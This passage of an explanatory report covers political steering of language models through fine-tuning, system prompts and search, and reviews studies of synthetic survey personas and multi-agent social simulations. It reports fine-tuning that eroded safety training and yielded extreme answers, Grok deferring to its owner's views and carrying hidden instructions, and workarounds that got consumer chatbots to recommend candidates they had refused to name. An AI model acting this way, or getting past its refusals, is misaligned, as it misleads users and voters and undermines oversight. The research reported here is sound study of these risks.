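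Those examples had openly political content. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026) used material that a business might plausibly choose. One dataset contained answers to 200 economics questions from a free-market point of view, written in dry academic prose that named no party or politician. Another contained answers to the same questions from the left. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on each through OpenAI's commercial service, whose moderation screening passed all the datasets. A judge then scored the models' answers on other subjects, such as criminal justice and the environment, from 0 (right) to 1 (left).

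| Training data | Number of examples | Average shift on other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Free-market economics | 200 | −0.19 |
| Left-wing economics | 200 | +0.17 |
| Business advice with a free-market slant | 62 | −0.14 |
| Business advice with a left-wing slant | 62 | +0.13 |
| Workplace advice with a focus on diversity | 50 | +0.15 |

Three other judge models, two of them from companies other than OpenAI, gave nearly the same ratings. The effect extended to the literal meanings of "left" and "right", with the free-market models more often choosing to turn right or stir clockwise. But the effect was much smaller in Gemma 3 12B, at −0.04 and +0.09. The supposedly balanced economics data moved GPT-4.1 to the right, so a developer can shift a model's politics even when trying not to.

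This spread mostly helps someone building a synthetic persona, because examples about one subject give the model a consistent outlook on subjects nobody scripted. Graham and colleagues compared fine-tuning with a system prompt containing five of the same examples. The prompt produced most of the shift on economics but much less on other subjects. The comparison is uneven because the fine-tuned model saw 200 examples four times each, and a longer prompt might close some of the gap. *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned models to five positions from progressive left to conservative right, and found that adding an explicit political instruction afterwards made no significant difference.

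### Side effects

The same spread can ruin a persona by giving it extreme views. When the model that Graham and colleagues trained on left-wing economics was asked to make the best case for violent revolution, its answer was that redistribution usually requires violence or a credible threat of it. A model trained on free-market economics produced text attributing most of the difference in IQ scores between Black and white people to genes. An operator who wanted the persona of a mild-mannered neighbour with doubts about a carbon tax could end up with an account that posts similar claims and is quickly reported by other residents.

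Ideology doesn't fully explain these outbursts. The free-market model's extremity score rose from 0.09 to 0.28 on prompts designed to draw out far-right views, and from 0.11 to 0.31 on prompts designed to draw out far-left views. A model that had simply become right-wing should not have become more extreme in both directions. Fine-tuning probably also weakened the training that normally restrains such answers. Earlier research found that this happens even with harmless data, though Graham and colleagues present the effect they found as distinct from that kind of forgetting.

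Checking each training example is not enough to prevent this. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) trained models on answers that were appropriate in their own setting, then tested the models in a different setting where the same behaviour was wrong. On gender equality, the rate of unacceptable answers rose from at most 3.4% to between 29% and 51%.

Graham and colleagues reduced these shifts by mixing in an equal amount of ordinary assistant data. The left-wing economics model kept about half of its shift, while the free-market one kept a significant shift in only two of ten categories. Results are more encouraging for models that became broadly malicious after training on insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reversed that effect with 200 harmless examples, and *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) avoided it by stopping the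 training early, once the model had learned the task. Neither remedy has an obvious equivalent for politics. A model can learn to write insecure code without becoming malicious, but there may be no clear boundary between free-market economics and a wider right-wing outlook.

### Grok and its owner

A provider, the company that builds and runs a model, can use any of these methods on everyone who talks to the model. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is the best-documented case. In May 2025 it kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised modification and promised to publish Grok's system prompts, according to *Grok, Elon Musk's AI chatbot, seems to get right-wing update*. Fortune (2025) reported that in July new instructions told Grok to assume that some information from the media was biased and to be "politically incorrect".

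The New York Times used the published prompts to test how each change had affected Grok's answers. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes how reporters asked Grok 41 questions from a University of Chicago opinion survey under the system prompts that xAI had used at different times. According to a passage quoted by FlowingData (2025), by 11 July the updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right, particularly on government and the economy, and about a third to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion. Digital Watch's *Musk’s influence puts Grok at the centre of AI bias debate* reports that later changes brought Grok closer to neutrality again. A few sentences from the owner could evidently shift the answers of a model used by millions, though not always in the direction the owner seemed to want.

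Grok 4 looked for Musk's opinions even though its prompt did not contain them. xAI explained that when the model was asked what it thought, it reasoned that an AI has no opinions and searched for what Musk or the company had said. Willison (2025) quotes this explanation and the new instruction that followed, which required answers to come from "independent analysis". A model's knowledge of who made it can therefore act as a political cue, much as a user's stated party does.

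Search results can also steer a model's political answers. In October 2026, the research studio Convovo asked two models through their developer interfaces whom to vote for in nearly 500 races in the US midterm elections, and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Grok 4.7 named the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT-6.1 Sol the Democrat in 97%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). A Christian conservative voter guide appeared in the search results for 39% of Grok's answers. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports that without web access, Grok declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases. This is consistent with the sources driving its choices, but a refusal doesn't show which candidate Grok would have picked.

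OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The consumer versions of both chatbots declined to answer, but Convovo's director, Tapan Parikh, used simple workarounds to get similar recommendations from them, according to the Ukrainian report *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026).

### Tests of even-handedness and a federal order

Providers have published more flattering results from their own tests. In October 2025, OpenAI described a test with about 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A model graded the answers for five faults, including expressing political opinions as personal views, covering only one side and escalating the user's slant. OpenAI reported about 30% less bias in its GPT-5 models than in their predecessors, and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real responses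 showed signs of political bias. That estimate counts responses to non-political requests, such as those for recipes and code, so the rate among political responses would be higher.

Anthropic's test, published a month later, used 1,350 pairs of mirrored requests, such as an essay for a policy and an essay against it. A Claude model judged whether both answers showed the same depth and willingness to help. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The test measures how equally a model helps two sides. A model can score well and still lean heavily one way when forced to choose, so Grok 4's high score is compatible with the rightward shift that the Times found in Grok's answers. The test would also do little to hinder someone running synthetic personas, since a model that writes equally good posts for both camps would pass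 it.

A July 2025 executive order told US federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Vendors can meet the disclosure requirement by documenting, for example, the system prompt, without handing over the model's parameters. The order does not apply to what companies offer the public, or to unintentional changes such as the rightward shift that balanced economics data caused in GPT-4.1. Both sides remain suspicious of providers. Molloy (2026), in *The Right’s “Liberal Bias” Con Is Alive and Well*, objects to Vice-President Vance's warning that the people building AI will push their politics into every answer, and says Musk is the one who has been caught doing it.

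### Who can change what

| Who | What they can change | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| User of a chatbot | Messages, stored memories, custom instructions | The provider's training and hidden instructions |
| Deployer building on a commercial model | System prompt, sources the model searches, sometimes parameters through a fine-tuning service | The provider's rules, data screening and monitoring |
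| Provider | Everything, including training data and internal states | Law, customers, publicity and imperfect control over side effects |
| Holder of open weights | Prompts, parameters and internal states | Hardware, skill and the quality of the model |

Deployers and holders of open weights differ less in what they can do to a model than it seems. Graham and colleagues never had GPT-4.1's parameters, but still changed its politics by training it on data that passed OpenAI's checks. Activation steering, however, requires access to the numbers inside the model, which commercial services don't normally offer. Anyone who downloads an open model has that access, and Tam ran the whole project on a single data-centre graphics processor. A provider can suspend a deployer's account, but has no way to recall a downloaded model.

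The Times could reconstruct Grok's shifts because xAI had published its system prompts, and anyone could run the old ones again. That method doesn't detect changes a company makes in training, or instructions it leaves out of the published prompts. Begeek reports that Convovo's researchers found additional, invisible instructions in some of their requests to Grok.

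## Whether personas match the people they stand for

An operator can steer a model far to the left or right and still get personas that don't resemble real people. It is hard to call a simulated retired mechanic's view of the carbon tax wrong, because some real mechanic probably shares it. A thousand personas are easier to check, because researchers can compare their answers with surveys that record the age, occupation, party and opinions of thousands of people. They have done so many times since 2023, mostly to find out whether synthetic respondents could replace human ones, who cost more and increasingly refuse to take part.

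### Building a respondent from a survey record

Researchers usually start with one real survey respondent's record. They turn some of the recorded attributes into a description, tell a model to answer as that person, and ask it a question the person also answered, leaving the real answer out of the prompt. After repeating this for every respondent, they can compare the real and synthetic samples by their average answers, the spread of answers, or the links between opinions, or they can compare each persona with the person it is based on. A synthetic sample can match the real averages but do badly on the other comparisons.

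Lisa Argyle and colleagues popularized the method in 2023 with what they called "silicon samples". According to a researcher's notes, *AI-generated survey data*, the choices of their GPT-3 personas in three US presidential elections correlated 0.90 to 0.94 with real votes, but nobody should expect the method to predict individuals.

Two other papers gave reasons to doubt that personas match people. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Shibani Santurkar and colleagues, which found that models' opinions differed systematically from those of demographic groups, and that some models trained on human feedback leaned left. In 2024, James Bisbee and colleagues had ChatGPT personas rate parties and social groups on a feeling thermometer. The overall averages were close to those of the Americans on whom the personas were based, but the personas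 were more hostile and more uniform. Their affective polarisation was about 60 points, compared with 55 for the people, and varied only half as much. *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters* (2026), an opinion piece for campaign professionals, cites another of the team's results, that 48% of the statistical relationships in the synthetic data differed significantly from the human ones, and nearly a third of those pointed the opposite way.

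Those were old models, but newer ones have the same weaknesses. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, used GPT-5.4 to imitate 2,012 Singapore residents on immigration and ethics. The average answers were moderately accurate, but the answers still varied too little, and the pattern of which opinions went together bore little resemblance to the pattern among real Singaporeans. Morris, Leff and Enns, in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, a report from the survey firm Verasight, found no benefit from newer or larger models.

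### Over-determination

Suchecki and Florès offer an explanation for why the averages match better than everything else. They took 14,000 people from the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries, and described each one to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini using 31 attributes: country, nine facts such as age and education, and ratings of 21 personal values. Each persona answered 15 questions on subjects including immigration, trust and climate change, one at a time and with no memory of its other answers. The researchers then fitted a regression to predict the answers from the attributes, and always tested it on people left out of the fitting.

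| Average over 15 questions | Humans | Gemini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance the attributes predict | 19% | 70% | 73% |
| Total variance (humans = 1) | 1 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Variance the attributes predict, same units | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Variance left over, same units | 0.81 | 0.26 | 0.15 |

Suchecki and Florès use the term "over-determination" to mean that a persona's attributes predict its answers far better than the same attributes predict real people's answers. A persona gives roughly the typical answer for its profile, while the answers of real people who share that profile vary widely.

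When the gap between two groups' average opinions stays the same, group membership explains more of the total variance if the members of each group are more alike. Suppose two groups of equal size rate a carbon tax from 0 to 100, and one averages 40 and the other 60. The overall average is 50, so each group is 10 points away from it and the variance between the groups is 10², or 100. If the standard deviation inside each group is 25, the variance within the groups is 625, and membership explains 100 ÷ 725, or about 14%, of the total. If the standard deviation is 8, the variance within the groups is 64, and membership explains 100 ÷ 164, or about 61%.

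| | Real public | Synthetic public |
|---|---|---|
| Group averages | 40 and 60 | 40 and 60 |
| Standard deviation inside each group | 25 | 8 |
| Variance that membership explains | 14% | 61% |
| Chance that a random member of the first group likes the tax more than a random member of the second | 29% | 4% |

The last row assumes bell-shaped distributions. The synthetic public looks far more divided than the real one because its groups hardly overlap, while the real groups overlap a great deal. A pollster who compared only the group averages would miss this, since those match.

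The synthetic public in this example also varies less overall than the real one, but over-determination can occur without low variance. If the group averages were 29 and 71 and the standard deviation inside each group were 17, the total variance would be almost the same as in the real public, yet group membership would explain 60% of it. Something like this happened with Gemini, whose answers varied more than people's on six of the 15 questions. On whether children should learn obedience, the variation explained by persona alone was about a fifth larger than all the variation among humans. Adding random noise would not repair such answers, because the groups are already too far apart.

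Some of the contrast with humans is built into the design. People differ in many ways that the 31 attributes don't cover, but the model has no other information about its character, so two identical personas can differ only by chance. The researchers also removed most of that chance for Gemini by running it at a temperature of zero, which makes a model pick the most probable token. The GPT-5-mini result is better evidence because that model ran with its normal randomness and could have given answers as scattered as people's. When Suchecki and Florès asked it the same questions three times, the variation between runs was only 12% of the variation that the attributes leave unexplained in humans. Careless answers by the humans can't explain the gap either, unless more than three quarters of the variation in a typical human answer is noise.

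The personas also matched individuals poorly. Their answers correlated 0.28 (Gemini) and 0.26 (GPT-5-mini) with those of the people they were based on, whereas the regression fitted to human answers reached 0.44 using the same attributes. The models gave too much weight to whichever attribute sounded most like the question. How much someone valued nature accounted for 62% of the predictable part of GPT-5-mini's answers about personal responsibility for climate change. In people's own answers it accounted for 25%, less than the country they lived in.

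The personas' averages were not always right either. They differed from the human averages by about half a standard deviation, and the personas were more worried about climate change, less religious and much more interested in politics. A fifth of the real respondents said they were not at all interested in politics, compared with one persona in a thousand.

### Opinions that fit together too well

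If a few attributes drive the answers to many questions, those answers will also be correlated. Suchecki and Florès estimate that people's answers to the 15 questions varied along almost ten independent dimensions and the personas' along about five. A persona's opinions are therefore easier to predict from one another than a person's are. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, also found that personas' answers were more correlated than people's. They tested 28 models on 52 questions from the 2024 General Social Survey, a long-running American survey.

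Political scientists have argued since the 1960s that most citizens form their opinions issue by issue, and that mainly the politically engaged hold consistent ideologies. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, show that standard personas behave like a population of the engaged minority. They tested three models on American surveys, giving each persona a party, an ideology and demographics. The personas' opinions on unrelated subjects, such as climate policy and care for veterans, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as those of real people, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variance.

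The newest and strongest of the three models, GPT-6.1 Sol, was the most extreme on every measure. The gap between its Democratic and Republican personas was 2.2 times the real gap, and the spread within each party was 41% of the real spread. But it answered the whole questionnaire at once, which may have made its answers more consistent, while the two open models answered item by item. The comparison does not show that stronger models make worse personas, but it also provides no evidence that greater capability solves the problem.

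### A group as outsiders see it

A caricature exaggerates what distinguishes a group and leaves out the variety inside it. One possible reason models produce caricatures is that much of their training text about a group comes from people outside it. Angelina Wang and colleagues reported in 2025 that models given a demographic label tend to answer the way outsiders talk about the group.

Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, looked for this in the beliefs that American partisans hold about each other. One of the surveys they imitated asked Democrats and Republicans to rate both parties on traits such as morality and intelligence. The gap is the difference between how a party's members and its opponents rate that party. The effect size divides the gap by the typical spread of answers within the two groups. These are the figures for Democrats:

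| | Gap | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Real partisans | 1.63 | 2.2 |
| Mistral Small, short profile | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Mistral Small, long life story | 1.02 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o agents | 1.26 | 3.6 |

Personas evidently do not always exaggerate. A version of Mistral Small that had not been trained to act as an assistant showed almost no partisan hostility when given only a list of demographic answers. The GPT-4o agents, which reasoned step by step from an expert-style analysis of a life story, produced a partisan gap somewhat smaller than the real one. Their effect size was still too large because their answers were less than half as spread out as real people's. By the same calculation as in the carbon-tax example, party would explain about 55% of the variance in real people's ratings and 77% in the agents' ratings.

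The models did worse at reproducing what partisans believe the other side thinks. Real partisans overestimate how extremely the other side judges both parties. For Democrats, the GPT-4o agents and Llama 3.1 70B with short profiles underestimated this instead, so such personas are of little use for studying perceived polarisation.

Personas can also misrepresent a population by leaving groups out. *The Personality Trap* (Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) gave five older models the answers to a personality questionnaire and had them invent a person to match, including race and politics. Of GPT-4o's characters, 99% were white, 65% were centrists, 35% were progressives and about one in 800 was a conservative. GPT-3.5 invented no conservatives. The questionnaire answers were synthetic and based on a group of young students, so they do not represent a country's population, but even students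 include more conservatives than that. An operator who used a model to invent the members of a fake community would have to specify its conservatives by hand.

### Attempts at repair

Adding detail to a persona does not reliably make its answers more accurate. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) compared models given personas with eight demographic attributes to the same models with no persona. Across more than 70,000 answers to World Values Survey questions, the personas did not clearly improve accuracy overall, and they shifted some of the error onto underrepresented groups. Both models were small, and one was old. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, which tested GPT-5, found that additional information could lower accuracy.

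The kind of detail in a persona seems to matter more than the amount. In *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, Lee and Perelli (2026) built personas from traces of people's behaviour in public data. When the data came from an unrelated source, these personas rarely predicted survey answers better than basic demographics did, mainly because the people who produced the data were from the wrong demographic groups. Matching the personas to the right groups improved the results substantially. Personas based on answers to earlier survey questions also predicted answers to new questions better as the record grew longer, though getting that record requires a survey.

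Kang and colleagues used models to invent the missing detail. They put open-ended interview questions to models that had not been trained as assistants, and each model built up a life story answer by answer. A second model rejected answers that contradicted earlier ones or made no sense. The researchers then matched the stories to the demographics of real respondents. In the hostility survey, this raised Mistral Small's gap for Democrats from 3% of the real gap to 62%. Across the five models that used the stories, the figure ranged from 43% to 77%. Longer stories worked better. In a separate test, screening out contradictions cut the distance between synthetic and human answers by 41% for Democrats and 54% for Republicans.

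Researchers at the survey platform Prolific had models simulate the answers of 996 Americans, giving them anything from no information to demographics plus an interview transcript for each person. They concluded that simulated answers suit exploratory research but cannot replace human measurement, according to Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study*. Suchecki and Florès describe a larger project in which Peng and colleagues ran 19 studies with "digital twins", personas each built from detailed data about one real person. The twins' answers had a correlation of only about 0.2 with those of the real people.

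Bang and colleagues tried to restore the variety within each party instead of copying individuals. They gave each persona a level of political engagement, a random set of values and, on some issues, a stated view that differs from what people with its politics usually think. Less engaged personas differ more often. The researchers then adjusted the answers to match real poll results overall and within each party.

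The simpler fixes compared with the new personas, such as a higher temperature or a reminder that real people hold mixed views, loosened the links between opinions mainly by making each persona answer more randomly. When people answered the same questions ten days apart, 8% of their answers crossed the midpoint of the scale. For the open model Qwen, the figure was 15% to 18% with the simpler fixes and 7% with the new personas. A persona that changes sides as often as those with the simpler fixes would look odd on a forum and would fill a simulated panel with opinion changes that real people didn't make.

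With the methods set to 90% of human consistency, the new personas reproduced the correlations between opinions best in all six combinations of two open models and three surveys. Their error beyond the small difference expected by chance between two samples of real people was between about a fifth and two thirds lower than that of the best competing method. The new personas helped less with GPT-6.1 Sol. After the researchers adjusted that model's answers within each party, simply telling it that people hold mixed views worked better than using the new personas.

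A more radical fix is to drop the role-play and ask the model directly how a group's answers are distributed. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, divided Americans into 20 groups by race, gender and ideology and took 84 policy questions from a large 2022 survey. For each group and question, they compared having GPT-4o mini play a member of the group 20 times with asking it once what percentage of the group would choose each answer. The single request came closer to the real distribution in 77% of cases. Role-played answers varied far too little, with standard deviations 0.42 too small on average, while those of the direct estimates were 0.04 too large. The model may have seen summaries of the survey in training, but that would not obviously favour either method. It can apparently estimate how much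 a group disagrees better than it can reproduce that disagreement through role-play. Direct estimates are useful to pollsters, but less so to operators of fake accounts, who still need the model to play a character.

### Where averages are enough

Many practical questions need only an average or a ranking. Suchecki and Florès cite a method that PyMC Labs developed with Colgate-Palmolive, in which models answer in free text and software converts the text into ratings. Across 57 surveys about personal-care products, it ranked the products nearly as consistently as people do when they are asked twice. Suchecki and Florès think synthetic respondents can help test questionnaires, explore which way opinion leans and compare broad segments of a population. The polling company Gallup sees similar uses in research design and promises never to present simulated responses as human ones.

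Political polling is harder because the questions worth paying for are often new. In tests by Morris and colleagues, a simulated electorate came within 2.1 points of a real poll on Donald Trump's approval and within 1.8 points on which party people would vote for in congressional elections. On newer or less prominent questions, it was off by up to 12.8 points. A model can learn Trump's approval rating from the many existing polls, but a campaign could look up those polls itself.

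In 2026, campaigns could hold focus groups of simulated voters, and researchers began to write rules for them. Karpas (2026), in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, interviewed Claudio Novelli of Yale's Digital Ethics Lab about a preprint called "Fake Plastic Voters". Novelli's team advises parties not to use simulated groups to learn how voters make sense of politics, because a model's transcript lacks the silences and embarrassment of a real discussion. The team says parties may use them to help make decisions, for instance by testing a message, depending on how risky the decision is and how closely the simulation resembles real voters. It accepts their use for brainstorming inside the campaign, but not for choosing whether to enter an alliance. Novelli also warns that models reproduce average behaviour well but outliers badly, and that outliers often influence everyone else.

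Bang and colleagues tested how personas respond to messages by repeating an experiment on news stories framed in different ways. The stories moved real people's views on the related spending by 0.10 standard deviations on average, but moved ordinary Qwen personas by 0.64 and the improved ones by 0.39 to 0.48. The personas mostly reacted where real people did, so a campaign might learn from them which of several messages works best, but it would greatly overestimate how much any message would change people's views.

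*Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters* warns that plausible answers are more dangerous than ridiculous ones because campaigns under time pressure will accept the plausible ones. Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies campaign technology at Syracuse University, told Karpas of a wider worry that politicians may ask AI what the public thinks and then tell the public that this is what it thinks. A politician who relied on personas like those of Suchecki and Florès would tell voters that almost all of them care about politics.

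## What happens when personas interact in simulations

The personas in those studies answered questions alone. Accounts on a platform also read each other's posts and decide whom to follow, so errors in individual personas might grow or cancel out when many of them interact. Researchers study this with generative social simulations, which are agent-based models like the spiral-of-silence model, except that a language model rather than a fixed formula determines each agent's choices.

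### A platform with 500 agents

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, built a stripped-down version of Twitter. Each of their 500 agents started as a respondent to the American National Election Studies (ANES), a survey that runs every four years. The researchers turned the person's age, income, religion, party and other answers into a persona, and a model added an occupation and hobbies. The program then repeated a short cycle 10,000 times:

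1. It picks an agent at random and shows it ten posts: five from accounts the agent follows and five popular ones from accounts it doesn't.
2. The agent reposts one of them, or picks one of ten news headlines and writes a post about it.
3. If the agent reposts something, it also decides whether to follow the author.

By the end, the agents mostly followed members of their own party. The usual measure of this is the E–I index:

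(ties between parties − ties within parties) ÷ all ties

The measure of cross-party following runs from −1, when nobody follows anyone in the other party, to +1, when nobody follows anyone in their own. The average over five runs was −0.84, so about 8% of follows crossed party lines. Attention was also very unequal, with 10% of posts getting 90% of the reposts. More partisan agents attracted slightly more followers, but the correlation was only 0.11, so partisanship explained about 1% of the variation in follower numbers.

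Larooij and Törnberg conclude that such problems can arise without algorithmic curation, from the way reposting builds the network. However, their basic platform did use a simple algorithm that filled half of each feed with popular posts. When they replaced those with the newest posts, the segregation remained, but the inequality fell from 0.83 to 0.51 on a scale from 0 (everyone has equally many followers) to 1 (one account has them all). The conclusion therefore holds better for segregation than for inequality.

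They also tried five other changes. Showing agents more posts from the other party had almost no effect. Favouring posts that scored well on empathy and reasoning raised the share of cross-party ties from about 8% to 13%, the best result of the six changes, but it also concentrated attention on fewer posts.

*Emergence of human-like polarization among large language model agents* (Piao, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reported polarisation in a network of thousands of agents. An earlier experiment, *Polarization of Autonomous Generative AI Agents Under Echo Chambers* (2024), found that groups of agents could move towards extreme positions when they talked in an echo chamber. Together, these results made it seem that agents naturally polarise when they interact.

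### Agents that end up agreeing

Other simulations produced the opposite result. In *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents*, Chuang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) gave ten GPT-3.5 agents different personas and starting opinions about a claim, from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). At each of 100 steps, one agent wrote a tweet, another reacted to it, and a separate model converted the reaction into a number.

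When the claim was scientifically false, such as that global warming is a conspiracy by governments, the agents' final opinions were close together, averaging −1.70. The personas who had initially believed the claim came to reject it. When the claim was true, the average was only +0.60. Every prompt introduced the claim as an assertion of "Theory XYZ", so besides knowing the facts, the agents may have been somewhat inclined to reject anything presented that way.

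The agents stayed divided when Chuang and colleagues told them to believe only what supported their existing views. On the false scientific claims, the standard deviation of their opinions was 1.49 at the start and 1.44 at the end, so the instruction mostly stopped opinions from moving and did not drive them further apart.

Agents also converge on questions that facts can't settle. In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (2024), Republican and Democratic agents drifted towards the model's own leaning, even when no neutral agent took part. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues ran ten-round debates on climate change, guns, immigration and abortion. The Republican agents moved towards the others, while the Democratic and neutral ones stayed roughly where they began. But agents from the same party sometimes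 hardened their views when they debated each other. *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that alignment training inclines models to seek consensus even without a persona.

The design of a simulation can also determine its outcome. Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026) had agents debate whether a ship whose parts have all been replaced is still the same ship in *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*. Opinions tended to converge when the network had many links between the two camps, and could stay apart when it had few. Two models behaved differently in comparable networks. The rules also mattered, because an agent that rejected an argument automatically moved one step away from it on a seven-point scale, whereas real people often just keep their opinion. The number of agents can also change the result. Flint et al. (2026)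 found in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* that interaction could magnify, create or reverse a model's biases, and that these effects did not grow steadily with group size.

Much of the conflict between the two sets of results arises because the simulations let different things change. In Larooij and Törnberg's platform, only the network changes. They measured each agent's partisanship from the original survey answers, so no agent could become more extreme. Their "polarisation" is segregation in who follows whom, not ideological, affective or perceived polarisation. Chuang and colleagues let opinions change but paired agents at random, so no agent could avoid those it disagreed with.

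### Removing a few sentences

If the personas' politics are fixed, how those politics are worded could matter a great deal. Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026) tested this in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, using the same platform with 500 agents, 5,000 steps and ten runs per setting. Törnberg also co-wrote the 2025 study.

Each agent had a private persona, which was included in every prompt and guided its choices, and a public biography of at most 140 characters, which other agents saw when deciding whether to follow the agent. One private persona described a married 32-year-old data analyst from California who considered herself slightly liberal and liked wine tasting. She was also a strong Democrat who had voted for Joe Biden, loved Democrats and journalists, and hated Donald Trump and the National Rifle Association.

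The words "love" and "hate" came from a conversion rule that the 2025 study had also used. If a respondent rated a group at 90 or more on the 100-point feeling thermometer, the persona description included "You love" followed by the group's name. If the rating was 10 or less, it used "You hate" instead. The researchers first removed these sentences, then also removed the sentence about party, and finally the one about voting. They always kept the demographics, the ideology, the interests and the problems the person considered most important.

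Before interacting, each agent answered questions about both parties. The table shows how their answers and the later network changed as the researchers cut the private persona.

| Removed from the private persona | Gap in warmth between the parties | Traits given to each party | Ties between the parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 points above the survey | Own party gets nearly all the good ones, the other nearly all the bad ones | Almost none |
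| Loves and hates | Matches the survey | Unchanged | Little change |
| Also party | Below the survey | Less one-sided | Republicans approach the real rate |
| Also vote | Below the survey | Less one-sided | Democrats approach it too |

The main results come from GPT-4o mini, and three other models gave similar results. In these runs the feed favoured posts from the opposing party, so agents with full personas had many chances to follow opponents, but they hardly ever did. Removing the same sentences only from the public biographies made little difference. The agents' behaviour depended more on what they had been told about themselves than on what they could see about others. This fits the 2025 study, in which hiding biographies entirely also changed little.

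The "real rate" of 21.5% is the share of cross-party ties in a Twitter network of American legislators. By that measure, the 2025 simulation was more segregated than the legislators' network. Michailidis and colleagues also used a study of Twitter users in 2012, in which 33% of liberals followed conservatives and 20% of conservatives followed liberals. Those users all followed politicians, so neither network represents ordinary people.

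No version of the personas matched every benchmark. The version with realistic party feelings had too few cross-party ties, and party feelings were too weak in versions with realistic ties. When all three kinds of sentence were removed, 46% of Democratic agents said they would follow a Republican, which was above the benchmark. Republican agents were more reluctant to follow opponents, as in the 2012 data, but a later field experiment on Twitter found that the two parties preferred their own side equally. The researchers therefore advise using such removals to test how fragile a result is, not to search for the correct persona.

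This weakens the 2025 conclusion about platforms. If personas are instructed so strongly to love one side and hate the other, a redesigned feed has little chance of changing whom they follow. The small effects of the six redesigns might be due as much to the personas as to social media.

### Why party crowds out everything else

Michailidis and colleagues suggest that the problem is salience, or how much something matters to a person in a given situation. A survey asks everyone which party they support, including people who seldom think about it. That answer then appears in every prompt for the persona, so the data analyst is a strong Democrat even when she is choosing a headline about wine. Telling an agent that it never talks about politics may not help, because the instruction itself mentions politics.

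To test whether politics dominated only because the personas contained little else, the researchers added "You love soccer" to half the personas and "You hate soccer" to the other half. Political segregation did not change. As the researchers removed political sentences from the personas, the agents began to sort themselves by their views on soccer, but never as strongly as they had by party.

The salience explanation predicts the second result, since the remaining sentences should gain weight. But the models may also have learned from their training text that Americans choose whom to follow by party far more than by sport. A single sentence about soccer also poorly represents the rest of someone's life. A more direct test would keep the party and vary how much the persona cares about it. Michailidis and colleagues suggest building personas from interviews, in which people bring up what matters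 to them.

The way a persona is laid out can matter even when its content stays the same. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. They described the same payoff-maximising player in prose, in a bulleted list or in a table. Changing the format shifted GPT-5.2's rate of cooperation by up to 76 percentage points, while the same change shifted another model's rate by one point. In a separate simulation of an echo chamber, the measured polarisation depended on how the researchers had connected the agents in the network. Ye and colleagues argue that a claim about why something happens in society needs more testing against such changes in setup than a claim that it could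 happen, and that advice on policy needs the most.

### Agents and people reading the same comments

Two studies from 2026 compared each agent with a real person. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in Britain for their views on universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs, before and after they read three Reddit comments on each topic. Six models then played each participant, using the same comments and the person's demographics, personality scores and real starting view.

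Under these conditions, five of the six models showed no clear bias towards either side. Their errors for individuals were still large, averaging between 0.64 and 0.90 points on a five-point scale. The agents changed position more often than people did, but in smaller steps. Most of the models produced too many neutral answers and too few strong ones. Their rankings of how convincing the comments were had almost no relation to the participants' rankings.

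When the models had to guess the starting views from demographics and personality scores, all six got them wrong, and their final views were wrong too. Pohl and colleagues warn of "simulation drift", in which agents move away from the realistic starting point they need because each round starts from the views the previous one produced. For example, if a tenth of the remaining strong opinions softened in each round and none re-formed, about a third would be left after ten rounds.

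In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) used two political topics, immigration and fuel. They had 12 open-weight models play each of 341 participants from an earlier experiment. A participant rated how true a statement was, saw other people's ratings, could revise their own, and then chose whom to follow.

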